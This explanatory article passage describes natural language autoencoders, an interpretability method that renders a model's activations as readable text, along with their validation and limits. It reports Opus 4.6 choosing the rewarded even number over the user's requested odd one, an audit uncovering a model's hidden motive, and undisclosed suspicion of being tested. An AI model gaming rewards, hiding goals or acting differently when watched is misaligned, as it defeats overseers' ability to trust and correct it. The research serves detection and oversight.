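This objective does not require the text to make sense to people. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente's team therefore began by training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this step, the models explained about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activation vectors, and further training raised this to between 60% and 80%. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions also became more informative as reconstruction improved.

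The researchers checked for a hidden code in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

Researchers can also test causation by editing a description. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description indicated that the model was planning to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. The edit worked only about half the time, with the model often ending the line with "mouse" or "house".

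A second edit is more convincing because the new text didn't name the desired answer. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made odd numbers much more common.

### What the descriptions found

In the audit, agents with an NLA could identify the hidden motive without access to the model's training data. The NLA's training text did not include the invented Oxford documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the model that had learned from them. NLAs trained on a later layer produced descriptions of individual biases but not of reward models. When agents could search just the part of the training data that contained the documents, searching worked well and the NLA gave no further benefit.

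NLAs also helped researchers investigate why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions suggested that, well before it replied, the model represented the user as a non-native English speaker. This clue led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

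The researchers also used the method to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They read descriptions of 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the share of flagged responses. These results support using the method to compare tests, but they don't show what the model believes in any one case.

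### Invented details and high costs

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA might name a king or a source that the text doesn't mention. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Readers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model is thinking that way.

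The verbaliser is also a large network that nobody can read. It might infer information from a vector and report it as if the vector contained it. An SAE latent is a much simpler function of the vector, so it is less able to add information. NLAs also don't show which part of a vector led to a statement or how the model combines information across layers. For the rigged tool, the researchers used the NLA to form a hypothesis and an attribution graph to test it.

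NLAs need a lot of computation, which limits how widely people can use them. Training one for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, not counting the initial training on summaries. Each description is about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer conversations.

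A reader would need a way to summarise all that text. Language models can search and group the descriptions, but the groups would again need testing against the model's behaviour. An NLA also provides no fixed list of entries for an auditor to go through. It can reveal a concept that a dictionary lacks, but the model may still have concepts that never appear in the NLA's descriptions.
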